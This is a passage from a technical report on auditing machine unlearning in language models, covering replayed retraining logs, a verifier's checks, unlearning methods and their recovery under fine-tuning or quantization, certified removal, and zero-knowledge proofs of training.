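of the run. That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. Most runs on small datasets last several epochs, so every example appears in the first epoch and the saving is smaller still. In a run of five epochs, removing one example means repeating about 90% of the training on average. A hospital's letters might well arrive together in a late fine-tuning stage, which would make a restart practical. Letters scattered through web text at the start of training would not.

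After the restart, the developer still has to decide how to handle the gaps left by the removed examples. In the earlier model with a single weight, the second step used examples 6 and 3. To remove example 6, the developer returns to the checkpoint after the first step. It can then leave the gap empty, average over the remaining example, or move up the next example in the order.

| Second step | Average gradient | Weight after the step |
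|---|---|---|
| Original, with example 6 | −1.575 | 1.295 |
| Gap left empty, sum still divided by 2 | −0.0375 | 1.14125 |
| Average over example 3 alone | −0.075 | 1.145 |
| Example 2 moved up to fill the gap | −0.1875 | 1.15625 |

Each of the last three rows is a legitimate way to train without example 6, but they give three different weights. A verifier can ask for an exact match only after both sides have agreed on which method to use.

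### Replaying the old log with the letters left out

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a system that leaves the gaps from removed data empty and makes the result exactly repeatable. When a minibatch is too large for a GPU's memory, the training program splits it into smaller groups, called microbatches, and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. For every microbatch, the system logs the random seed, the learning rate, the optimizer step and the IDs of its examples in order.

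To remove data, the developer copies the dataset without it, loads a checkpoint from before the data was first used, and replays the logged training steps. Wherever the log lists a removed example, the program substitutes a fixed dummy text with a weight of zero, which adds nothing to the gradient. The program sums the losses instead of averaging them, because removing examples would change the average's divisor and rescale the contributions of the remaining examples. If every example in a minibatch has been removed, the program skips the update, because the optimizer's momentum could otherwise still move the weights.

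Abdullah X compared each filtered replay with a separate run that followed the same rules.

| Model | Examples removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 0.1% early, 1% in the middle, 1% late, or 5% at random | Identical in all four cases |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 5% at random | Identical |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 400 of 4,000 | Identical |

The weights and optimizer state matched bit for bit. With the smaller Pythia model, Abdullah X also tried two alternatives, dropping the removed examples from their microbatches and repacking the remaining data into full ones. Both gave different weights in all four cases, so a filtered replay is bit-identical to only one precisely defined kind of retraining.

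The log for the larger Pythia model took up only 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. But the replay took almost as long as the original run (3,136 seconds versus 3,183) because the first removed example appeared almost at the beginning. Every run continued training a finished model on a single GPU, so the results are weak evidence about pretraining on a large cluster. The two runs in each comparison also shared most of their code, so an error in that code would have affected both.

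For an audit, the main benefit is that the developer can no longer choose the minibatches. A verifier can use the old log and the list of letters to work out exactly what the new log should contain, so the developer cannot select replacement examples that imitate the letters, a form of data forging. This works only if the developer committed to the old log during the run. A developer that prepared for an order by filling the old log with imitations would reproduce them in the filtered run. Abdullah X's system does not address this, because its checksums detect accidental damage but not an operator who replaces both a file and its hash.

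### What the verifier has to check

Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest developer and suggest that authorities could inspect its code. A verifier that cannot make this assumption has to check five things, in this order:

1. **The list of data.** The verifier needs an identifier for every letter and a commitment to the complete training set. The list fails if the developer stored a second copy under another identifier or left a dataset out. The identifiers may also be personal data, for example if they contain patients' names, so Abdullah X suggests replacing them with coded markers.

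2. **The history of the starting checkpoint.** It must come from before the first use of any letter, which the developer could misreport. Replaying the run back to random weights would settle the question, but a timestamped hash of the checkpoint from before the hospital handed over the letters would be much cheaper, and would be enough unless the developer already had copies from elsewhere. In the Pythia experiments, the starting checkpoint was clean only with respect to the recorded continuation. If the original Pythia training had included the same texts, their influence would have remained.

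3. **The filter.** The verifier applies the list to the old log and compares the result with the new one. A filter that looks for exact text will miss a letter with different line breaks. Setting a letter's weight to zero while leaving its text in the batch may not be enough either. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text could still change how the model processes other examples, so the dummy text has to replace it.

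4. **The replay.** The verifier repeats the retraining and compares the checkpoints. As with any transcript, only a complete, exact replay is sure to expose a single segment in which the developer secretly used the letters, unless a cryptographic proof of retraining can take its place. The verifier should preferably use a separate implementation of the training code, so that it does not repeat the developer's errors.

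5. **The deployed weights.** The hash of the last checkpoint must match the model in use, or the developer could keep serving the old one. It could also fine-tune the new model on the old one's answers after the audit, so the verifier has to repeat this comparison from time to time.

SISA adds to the verifier's work because the developer retrains only one of 20 models, and the verifier also needs evidence that the other 19 never used the letters. A developer could have placed a copy in another shard or let the models exchange updates during training. The verifier can limit the audit to the retrained model only if someone verified the others when the developer first trained them. The verifier also has to check how the system combines the models' answers. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training an additional model to weigh the votes, but if its training data included a removed example,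 the developer would have to retrain that model too.

SISA's guarantee can fail even when the developer follows the procedure honestly. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that it holds only if removal requests do not depend on the models' earlier behavior. If people withdraw data after seeing what the models do, their choices may depend on how the developer divided the data into shards, and the remaining models can then differ statistically from models trained without the withdrawn data. A regulator that ordered the removal because the model had reproduced one of the letters would be making such a request. The paper shows how to obtain guarantees for these requests by selecting each shard's data independently of the others. If a system promises this stronger guarantee, a verifier would therefore have to check how the developer selected the data for each shard.

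### When the letters are gone but their contents remain

If all five checks succeed, the weights are exactly what the agreed training procedure produces without the listed letters. This may be enough for a regulator enforcing a patient's right to erasure, but it does not mean that the model has lost the information.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. They deleted these passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of the passages when they had deleted only exact matches, and about 1% when they had also deleted text that shared shorter sequences with the passages.

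Most of the remaining completions came from near-duplicates or from shorter fragments elsewhere in the data. Others were predictable patterns, such as counting, which a model can continue without having seen the passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore counts a sequence as part of the training data if any training sequence is within a chosen distance of it. A regulator could define the forget set in the same way, but it would have to set the distance before the retraining. The filter misses reworded letters if the distance is too short and removes other patients' records if it is too long.

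A developer can also exploit the gap on purpose. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on specially constructed texts until it could complete six target passages, although none of the texts shared a long enough sequence with the targets for the membership test to detect. One method was to train on many shorter fragments of the target. If the hospital's developer cut up the letters this way, a search for long matching sequences would find nothing, and every later check would succeed because the fragments would be part of the declared retain set.

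Text that seems harmless can help a model reproduce personal details. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) examined 177 email addresses that language models had memorized with the help of related text. When the models were retrained from the previous checkpoint without text containing the names in those addresses, they no longer reproduced 167 of them. Similarly, a patient's name in a newspaper report might help a model complete a detail from a letter, so removing only the letters may not remove everything the regulator is concerned about.

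Information from the letters could also reach the new model through synthetic data. If the developer used the old model to write practice questions for the new one, some of those questions could repeat a diagnosis from the letters. These questions would have their own identifiers and look like ordinary retained data. The verifier would have to find out where each synthetic text came from, and exclude or regenerate everything written by a model that had learned from the letters.

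Abdullah X also measured how the Llama model behaved before and after the exact removal of 400 questions and answers about invented authors. The distribution of its scores on those 400 examples barely changed. The model may simply have learned little about them in the original run. Nobody had measured its scores before that run, so Abdullah X draws no conclusion about forgetting.

### Filtering out a whole subject

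Retraining can remove knowledge if the developer leaves out a whole subject, which is closer to what a regulator worried about biological weapons would want. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which excluded 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage.

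The filtered models did no better than chance at choosing the best completion to questions about this material, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. They remained substantially resistant to relearning the material when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The tests used stand-in questions about biology rather than measuring the ability to make a weapon, and the models were far smaller than frontier models.

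Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given. When the question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. A hospital model retrained without the letters could still reveal a diagnosis if the developer connected it to a search tool that could find those letters.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing whole documents with removing only the relevant tokens. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They calculated that ordinary training would need about 30 times less computation to predict medical text as well as the largest document-filtered model, and more than 7,000 times less to match the largest token-filtered model. These factors grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored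 around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Short passages in otherwise unrelated documents help explain the difference. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2's developers found it had learned basic French, even though its English training documents contained only occasional French phrases. Their classifier also makes mistakes, but they found that a stricter threshold could largely compensate for these errors with enough training compute.

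A verifier can audit this kind of filter more easily than a promise to remove everything related to a patient. The filter is a program, so the developer can commit to it before training and the verifier can rerun it on a random sample of the original documents. If the developer had kept 1% of the documents that the filter should have excluded, checking about 300 of the documents that should have been excluded would give a 95% chance of finding one that was kept. Replay would then check that the weights came from training on the filtered dataset.

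Replaying random samples of the training run would not expose a few hidden documents, but the fine-tuning results suggest that a few would not restore the model's knowledge of the whole subject. The 305 million tokens used in those attacks equal about 0.06% of the original training data, so a developer could hide that amount in a long run with little risk of detection by random replay. The fine-tuning attacks did not test whether the same text would have more effect when mixed into the original training. For the patient letters, even a small amount of hidden text matters, because one sentence can contain the diagnosis.

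## Does a faithful replay of approximate unlearning show that the knowledge is gone?

Suppose the hospital's developer chooses approximate unlearning to avoid retraining, and runs 1,000 steps on the patient letters with a learning rate of 10⁻¹². The transcript lists the right letters and a published unlearning method, and every step replays without a mismatch. The model can still recite the letters, because the run hardly changed it. Neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers close to 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so an update of around 10⁻¹² usually rounds away, and most weights don't change at all.

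An auditor who read the settings would notice a learning rate that low, but a less extreme one could pass for normal practice. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the peak rates used in three unlearning benchmarks for language models, which range from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁸. By comparison, the Llama 3 model with eight billion weights was originally trained at 3 × 10⁻⁴. Developers keep the rate low to protect the model's other abilities, so a low rate is not a sign of cheating.

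Replay confirms the recorded steps, but whether the letters are gone depends on what those steps do to the model. Thudi and colleagues propose auditing unlearning as a procedure, and such an audit shows that the letters are gone only if the procedure is known to remove them. A cryptographic proof has the same limit. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) proves that a device applied an agreed unlearning operation to its model. The paper's experiments also compare the result with a retrained model, but the proof does not cover that comparison.

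### Three common methods

Most unlearning methods for language models fine-tune the trained model to lower a combined loss:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the second falls as the model improves on the retain set. The developer sets α to balance them. If α is very large, the run may remove almost nothing, but it will still replay correctly. The methods differ mainly in the first term.

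Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, then

L_forget = average of log p(x) over the forget set

Lowering this loss makes the letters less likely. With plain SGD and no retain term, the developer adds the gradient to the weights instead of subtracting it. The transcript would show the reversed sign and the letters in the minibatches. The verifier therefore needs the letters to replay the run, whereas in exact unlearning it checks that they are absent.

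The transcript would not show why the letters became less likely. The model may have lost the information, learned to avoid producing it, or stopped working altogether. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) observed the third outcome on TOFU, a benchmark with biographies of 200 invented authors. With gradient ascent alone, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and it produced gibberish. The loss has no lower limit, and the weight updates do not shrink once the model has stopped predicting the text.

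Negative preference optimization (NPO), their alternative, weakens the push as the text becomes less likely:

L_forget = (2/β) · average of log(1 + rᵝ), where r = p(x) / p₀(x)

Here p₀(x) is the probability under the original model, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The gradient for each text is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ). The table shows this multiplier for three values of β.

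| Probability of the text compared with the original model | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 1 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| A tenth | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 | under 0.001 |
| A hundredth | 1 | 0.77 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |

On TOFU, Zhang, Lin and colleagues got reasonable results with NPO when removing half of the training data, while earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth. A verifier also needs the original model to replay NPO, because every step uses p₀. Replay would confirm the recorded β, but not whether it was a sensible choice. With β = 10, the push to make a letter less likely nearly disappears once its probability has halved, and halving the probability of a long text is a negligible change. The loss also covers only the wording in the forget set, so replay doesn't show whether the model would reveal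 a diagnosis in other words.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with WMDP, a set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Let h(t) be the activations for token t at a chosen layer and h₀(t) their values in the original model. RMU then uses

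L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c · u‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, and c sets how far along it the target lies (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025). So text from the forget set produces meaningless activations, while the model processes other text much as before.

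A transcript of RMU would show that the developer trained the activations for the letters towards c · u, but not whether the diagnoses are still stored in weights that the scrambled activations no longer use. The verifier should also check that u came from the committed seed, because a developer that can choose u may be able to change behavior unrelated to the letters. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one associated with truthfulness, and the model became more truthful as well as unlearning the material.

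### Recovery after fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether such methods remove facts or only hide them. They define removal with mutual information (how much one thing reveals about another). If Y is the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, the method has removed the answer when

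I(U(θ); Y) = 0

If unlearning has really removed the diagnosis in a patient's letter, then changing that diagnosis before training should not change the weights after unlearning in any predictable way.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so they estimated it with an experiment. They split a set of facts at random into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group would not help anyone guess the other. After applying unlearning to both groups, they fine-tuned the model on the first and tested it on the second. If the model answered the second group well, the answers must still have been in its weights. They measured

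Recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning) / (accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning)

The experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion weights, 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for each test. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and a version of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set. In models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other questions, the recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, was at least 88% for every method. Fine-tuning still recovered much of the knowledge of historical dates after stronger unlearning with RMU, when accuracy on the retain questions had fallen to 25%.

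The results differed for randomly generated birthdays that the model had learned in a separate fine-tuning stage. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. Deeb and Roger gave the same recovery fine-tuning to a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2%. If the patient letters entered the hospital model late, they might be easier to remove than letters scattered through pretraining, although one dataset is limited evidence for this.

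*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its auditing methods uncovered leftover knowledge in models that had unlearned facts from pretraining, but made little difference on TOFU, whose invented biographies the models had learned by fine-tuning. Good results on TOFU are therefore weak evidence that a developer's unlearning method removes knowledge learned in pretraining.

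The test by Deeb and Roger can reveal hidden knowledge but cannot prove that knowledge is gone. They expect it could miss facts that a method had hidden separately in different parts of the model. It also needs groups of facts that do not help predict each other, so it cannot test whether a general skill such as programming has been removed.

### Recovery after rounding

Knowledge can also return without any further training. Developers often quantize a finished model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. In the simplest form, they round each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size:

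Step size = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Because unlearning usually changes the weights very little, rounding them to 4 bits can nearly restore the original model. When the largest weight is 200, the step between rounded values is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the change remains.

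Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured this on models fine-tuned on news articles and on the Harry Potter novels. The table gives results for the novels, scored by how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, with 100 as a perfect match. Both unlearning methods included a term that kept the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
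|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At full precision, both unlearned models scored slightly lower than the retrained one, so an auditor who tested only those versions would have seen nothing wrong. With unlearning methods that protected other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. Two more advanced rounding methods gave similar results on the news articles.

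The hospital's developer could therefore pass a complete, exact replay and then, perhaps unknowingly, serve a 4-bit version that reproduces the letters. To prevent this, the verifier should treat quantization as the last step of the transcript and test the version that patients and doctors will use.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried a remedy that uses a larger learning rate but updates only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. When they used it with gradient ascent on the novels, 4-bit rounding barely changed the score, from 16.6 to 16.4. But in a version with a different retain term, the model's score on a truthfulness test dropped from 35.1 to 0.2. They describe the remedy as highly sensitive to its settings.

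### Methods designed to resist recovery

Researchers have since developed unlearning methods that better resist fine-tuning attacks. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) argues that fine-tuning reverses the part of unlearning that damaged the model's general performance. In 50 unlearning runs, a later fine-tuning attack undid only the changes made after performance on the retain set had worsened by 0.1%. The paper uses this to explain why Deeb and Roger, who allowed that performance to worsen by up to 5%, found high recovery rates. CIR removes the most widely shared directions from each update so that the model loses less of its other knowledge.

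Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a related explanation. A model's activations vary a lot in a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly in the rest. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the shared directions, and fine-tuning on related text quickly changes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, they derive

Share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

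where σ² is the variance in a direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. If fine-tuning reverses 95% of the change in one direction, it reverses only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore concentrates on the directions with little variance.

They tested it with the split-group design on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, using Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. MLP Breaking, one of the methods they built on, trains the outputs of certain layers to point in a direction unrelated to the original one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing would give about 25%. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

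| Method | After unlearning | After later fine-tuning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | not applicable | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The best combination scored close to chance even after fine-tuning, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Without CIR, adding MCU lowered RMU's score after fine-tuning only from 54.6% to 53.9%. All six methods scored between 20% and 32% before fine-tuning, so an auditor could not have identified the fragile ones from that test alone.

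*RepSelect* (2026) reports stronger results still, across three models and five datasets. After a fine-tuning attack, the reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best competing method. However, this probability is measured per token. On one dataset it fell by 13%, which leaves a 50-token answer with about 0.1% of its original probability, but a three-token answer, such as a short diagnosis, with 66%.

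The ranking of the older methods is less settled. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that NPO and similar methods generally resisted relearning better than RMU, whereas all the methods that Deeb and Roger tested did badly on facts from pretraining. The 2025 paper also warns that multiple-choice tests alone can make unlearning look more effective than it is. A regulator that accepts a method because it resisted existing attacks may have to reconsider when someone publishes a stronger attack, even though the transcript remains correct.

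### Distillation after unlearning

A developer can also start from new weights and use distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first used distillation to show that correct behavior does not prove the knowledge is gone. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so it must have kept some of its earlier knowledge.

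A randomly initialized student trained to copy the English-only model relearned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. Copying an unlearned model into such a student also slowed relearning, though how much depended on the unlearning method. The student learned the behavior that the teacher still showed, but mostly not the teacher's hidden abilities.

Training a new student takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

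Starting weights = (1 − a) · (unlearned weights) + a · b · (random noise)

Increasing a removes more of the old weights, while b sets the amount of noise. At the strongest setting, the model was as hard to retrain on the removed material as one trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. That result comes from small models and artificial tasks. On WMDP, with a model of about two billion weights, the method made relearning harder but lowered general knowledge by 4.88% on average, and some other methods struck a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little data for the repair.

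*Divergence Decoding* (2026) reports that repeated questions about the fictitious authors in TOFU drew no more information from its distilled model than from a retrained one. Here too, the model had learned the facts through fine-tuning, and the test used prompts rather than further training.

Distillation would make replay much more expensive. If the same 60% to 80% applied to the trillion-parameter example, the run would cost roughly $420 million to $550 million, and a full replay would cost as much. Auditing approximate unlearning is cheap because the runs are short, but short runs also tend to leave knowledge in the weights. The verifier would also have to check that the text used for distillation did not contain the letters, since a student could learn them from it.

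### Certified removal

For some models, a mathematical proof connects the steps to the removal. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call a method certified if its result is statistically hard to distinguish from a model trained without the data. Let A be the training procedure, which involves randomness, D the dataset, x the example to remove and M the removal method. For every dataset, every example in it and every set S of possible models, ε-certified removal requires

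e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) is in S) / P(A(D without x) is in S) ≤ e^ε

When ε is 0, the two probabilities are always equal. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the developer removed a letter or never used it. After examining the model, that person could be at most 52.5% sure of either answer if ε is 0.1, and 73% sure if ε is 1. A weaker version allows a small extra difference δ. Writing P₁ for the probability after removal and P₂ for the probability after training without x, it requires

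P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₂ + δ and P₂ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ

Roughly, δ limits the chance that the first guarantee fails.

The method of Guo and colleagues covers linear models, such as logistic regression, whose training loss has a single minimum. It estimates where that minimum would move without the example:

New weights = old weights + H⁻¹ · Δ

Δ is the removed example's contribution to the gradient, and H contains the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. Suppose the earlier model that learns an average is trained on 1, 2 and 6, so its weight is 3. For the 6, Δ is 3 − 6 = −3. The two remaining examples each contribute a curvature of 1, so H is 2. The new weight is 3 − 3/2 = 1.5, exactly the average of 1 and 2.

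For logistic regression the step is not exact, and even a tiny error can give the removed example away. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight is zero unless a particular example was in the training data. If removal leaves that weight at 0.001, anyone who inspects it knows the example was there. The developer therefore has to add a random term to the loss during the original training, large enough to hide the error. With n examples and regularization strength λ, the error in the gradient is at most

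1 / (λ² · (n − 1))

provided that no example's list of input values has a length above 1. For about a million examples and λ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01. It grows in proportion to the number of removals, so removing 300 letters one by one would raise it to 3. The developer would need correspondingly more noise from the start, or would have to retrain.

In this case a verified transcript does support a conclusion about removal. The verifier has to check that the original training reached the minimum, that the random term came from the required distribution, that the data satisfy the theorem's conditions, and that the developer calculated the removal step correctly. The developer must not choose the random term, because the guarantee depends on it being random. The term also cannot appear in a published transcript, because anyone who knew it could subtract it and look for the remaining error.

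The definition also allows a run that changes nothing. If the original training was differentially private, meaning that no single example could noticeably affect the distribution of possible models, the developer can leave the model alone and still satisfy certified removal. The transcript of the unlearning run could look just like the one with the learning rate of 10⁻¹². The two cases differ in how the developer trained the original model, so the verifier has to check that training too. Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose a significant amount of accuracy.

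Deep networks do not have a loss with a single minimum, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. It can still cover a linear classifier built on top of a network, as long as the network never saw the removed data and stays fixed. For a large language model, the curvature calculation alone is infeasible, because with eight billion weights H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and take up about 256 exabytes at four bytes per entry.

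Later research has sought guarantees that do not require a single minimum. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites two such papers from 2025: *Rewind-to-Delete*, on certified unlearning for nonconvex functions (which can have many minima), and *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) cites an earlier attempt, *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*. A regulator relying on such a method would have to confirm that its theorem's assumptions hold for the hospital model, because replaying the steps cannot do this. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, as developers ordinarily use them, have no such theorem.

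## Can a cryptographic proof replace re-execution?

To replay a run, a verifier needs the training data, the weights and enough hardware to repeat the computation. With a cryptographic proof, the verifier needs none of these. The developer does extra computation to produce a file that the verifier can often check in seconds. Researchers have proved whole training runs of tiny models and single fine-tuning steps of language models with up to 13 billion weights. Proving a language-model step took about a thousand times as long as computing it. Like an exact replay, a proof shows only that the developer carried out a specified procedure on specified data, not whether the procedure removes the patient letters.

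### A gradient step as equations

A proof system needs the computation written as a list of equations, called constraints. They form an arithmetic circuit, which only adds and multiplies whole numbers modulo a large prime. Expressing floating-point rounding takes many constraints, so developers usually switch to fixed-point numbers, multiplying every value by the same scale and rounding the result to a whole number.

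Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight w. The weight is 1.53, the input x is 1.5, the desired output y is 1 and the learning rate η is 0.1. With a scale of 100, these become 153, 150, 100 and 10. For a loss of half the squared error, one step of plain SGD gives these constraints:

| Part of the step | Constraint | With the numbers filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction p | w · x = 100 · p + r₁ | 153 · 150 = 100 · 229 + 50 |
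| Error e | e = p − y | 129 = 229 − 100 |
| Gradient g | e · x = 100 · g + r₂ | 129 · 150 = 100 · 193 + 50 |
| Update u | η · g = 100 · u + r₃ | 10 · 193 = 100 · 19 + 30 |
| New weight w′ | w′ = w − u | 134 = 153 − 19 |
| Limits | r₁, r₂ and r₃ are between 0 and 99; p, g and u are within an agreed range | 50, 50 and 30 |

The product of two scaled numbers includes the scale factor twice, so three of the constraints divide by 100 and keep the remainder. Without the limits in the last row, the developer could set p to 0 and r₁ to 22,950, satisfy every other constraint, and end at a weight of 1.68 instead of 1.34. A valid proof only shows that the listed constraints hold, so an auditor also has to check that the circuit contains every constraint it needs.

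Realistic circuits are much larger. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues trained a linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The circuit had about eight million constraints for three epochs on 100 examples of 10 inputs each. Functions such as exponentials are awkward to build from additions and multiplications, so developers approximate them or look up their values in a table that both sides know.

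### From equations to a short proof

The developer commits to the values in the circuit in a way that lets it later prove the result of a formula at any single point. The verifier then tests the developer's claims at random points. If the developer revealed every value instead, the verifier would have to repeat the whole calculation.

Many proof systems for neural networks use the sumcheck protocol, which suits long sums such as the entries of a matrix product. Suppose the developer claims that four committed numbers, 1, 4, 2 and 5, add up to 12. They are the values of f(X, Y) = 1 + X + 3Y when X and Y are each 0 or 1.

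1. The developer adds f(X, 0) and f(X, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 2X. The verifier checks that its values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 5 and 7, add up to 12.
2. The verifier picks a random X, say 3, for which the formula gives 11. The developer sends f(3, Y) = 4 + 3Y, and the verifier checks that 4 and 7 add up to 11.
3. The verifier picks a random Y, say 10, for which the formula gives 34. The developer has to prove from the commitment that f(3, 10) is 34.

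To claim a total of 13, the developer would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as 5 + 3X. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at a random X the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value. The developer would then have to defend that value in the next round, and the final check against the commitment would expose the error. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

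A proof is succinct if its size and checking time grow more slowly than the computation it covers. The developer can derive the random challenges by hashing its own messages, so anyone can check the finished proof later without interacting with the developer. The proof's security then depends on the assumption that the developer cannot break the underlying cryptography.

The exchange above is not yet secret, because the numbers 11 and 34 depend on the committed values. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how commitments that hide their contents solve this. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Formally, someone who did not know the secret values could simulate everything the verifier sees so well that no practical test could distinguish the simulation from the real exchange. A regulator could therefore check the hospital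 model's retraining without seeing its weights or the other patients' records.

### Joining the steps into a run

Each step's proof refers to a commitment to the weights before the step and another to the weights after it. A verifier could check every proof and confirm that each step starts from the commitment the previous step ended with, but a long run would produce far too many proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) merges them using recursion. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the developer can also prove that the check was done correctly. The proof for step 2 shows that step 2 is correct and that a valid proof exists for step 1, and each later proof covers the one before it in the same way. The verifier checks only the last proof, whose size does not depend on the length of the run.

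*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that merging proofs reduces the time and data needed to check them. On a laptop, checking one step's 220-kilobyte proof took 7.6 milliseconds. Checking 10,000 of them separately would take 76 seconds and 2.2 gigabytes of data, whereas a merged proof of the same steps took 132 milliseconds and 2.6 megabytes. The merged proof passes only if every step is valid, so the developer cannot hide a single altered segment, as it could from a verifier that replays a random sample.

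### Proving times since 2023

Garg and colleagues introduced zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023 and tested them on logistic regression. The table gives their results and those of a later system, ZkAudit, as listed in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | The whole run | 10 minutes, plus 62 minutes for commitments | 30 s | 350 MB |
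| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11 image classifier, 10 million weights | All steps so far, extended one step at a time | 15 minutes per step | 0.13 s | 1.63 MB |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 image classifier, 3.5 million weights | One step | 5.5 minutes | 0.006 s | 9 KB |

The revised version of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* gives a time of 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11 on a minibatch of 16 images. At that rate, proving a single pass through 50,000 images would take about 33 days. Later papers also quote 22 minutes per step, which comes from the February 2024 version.

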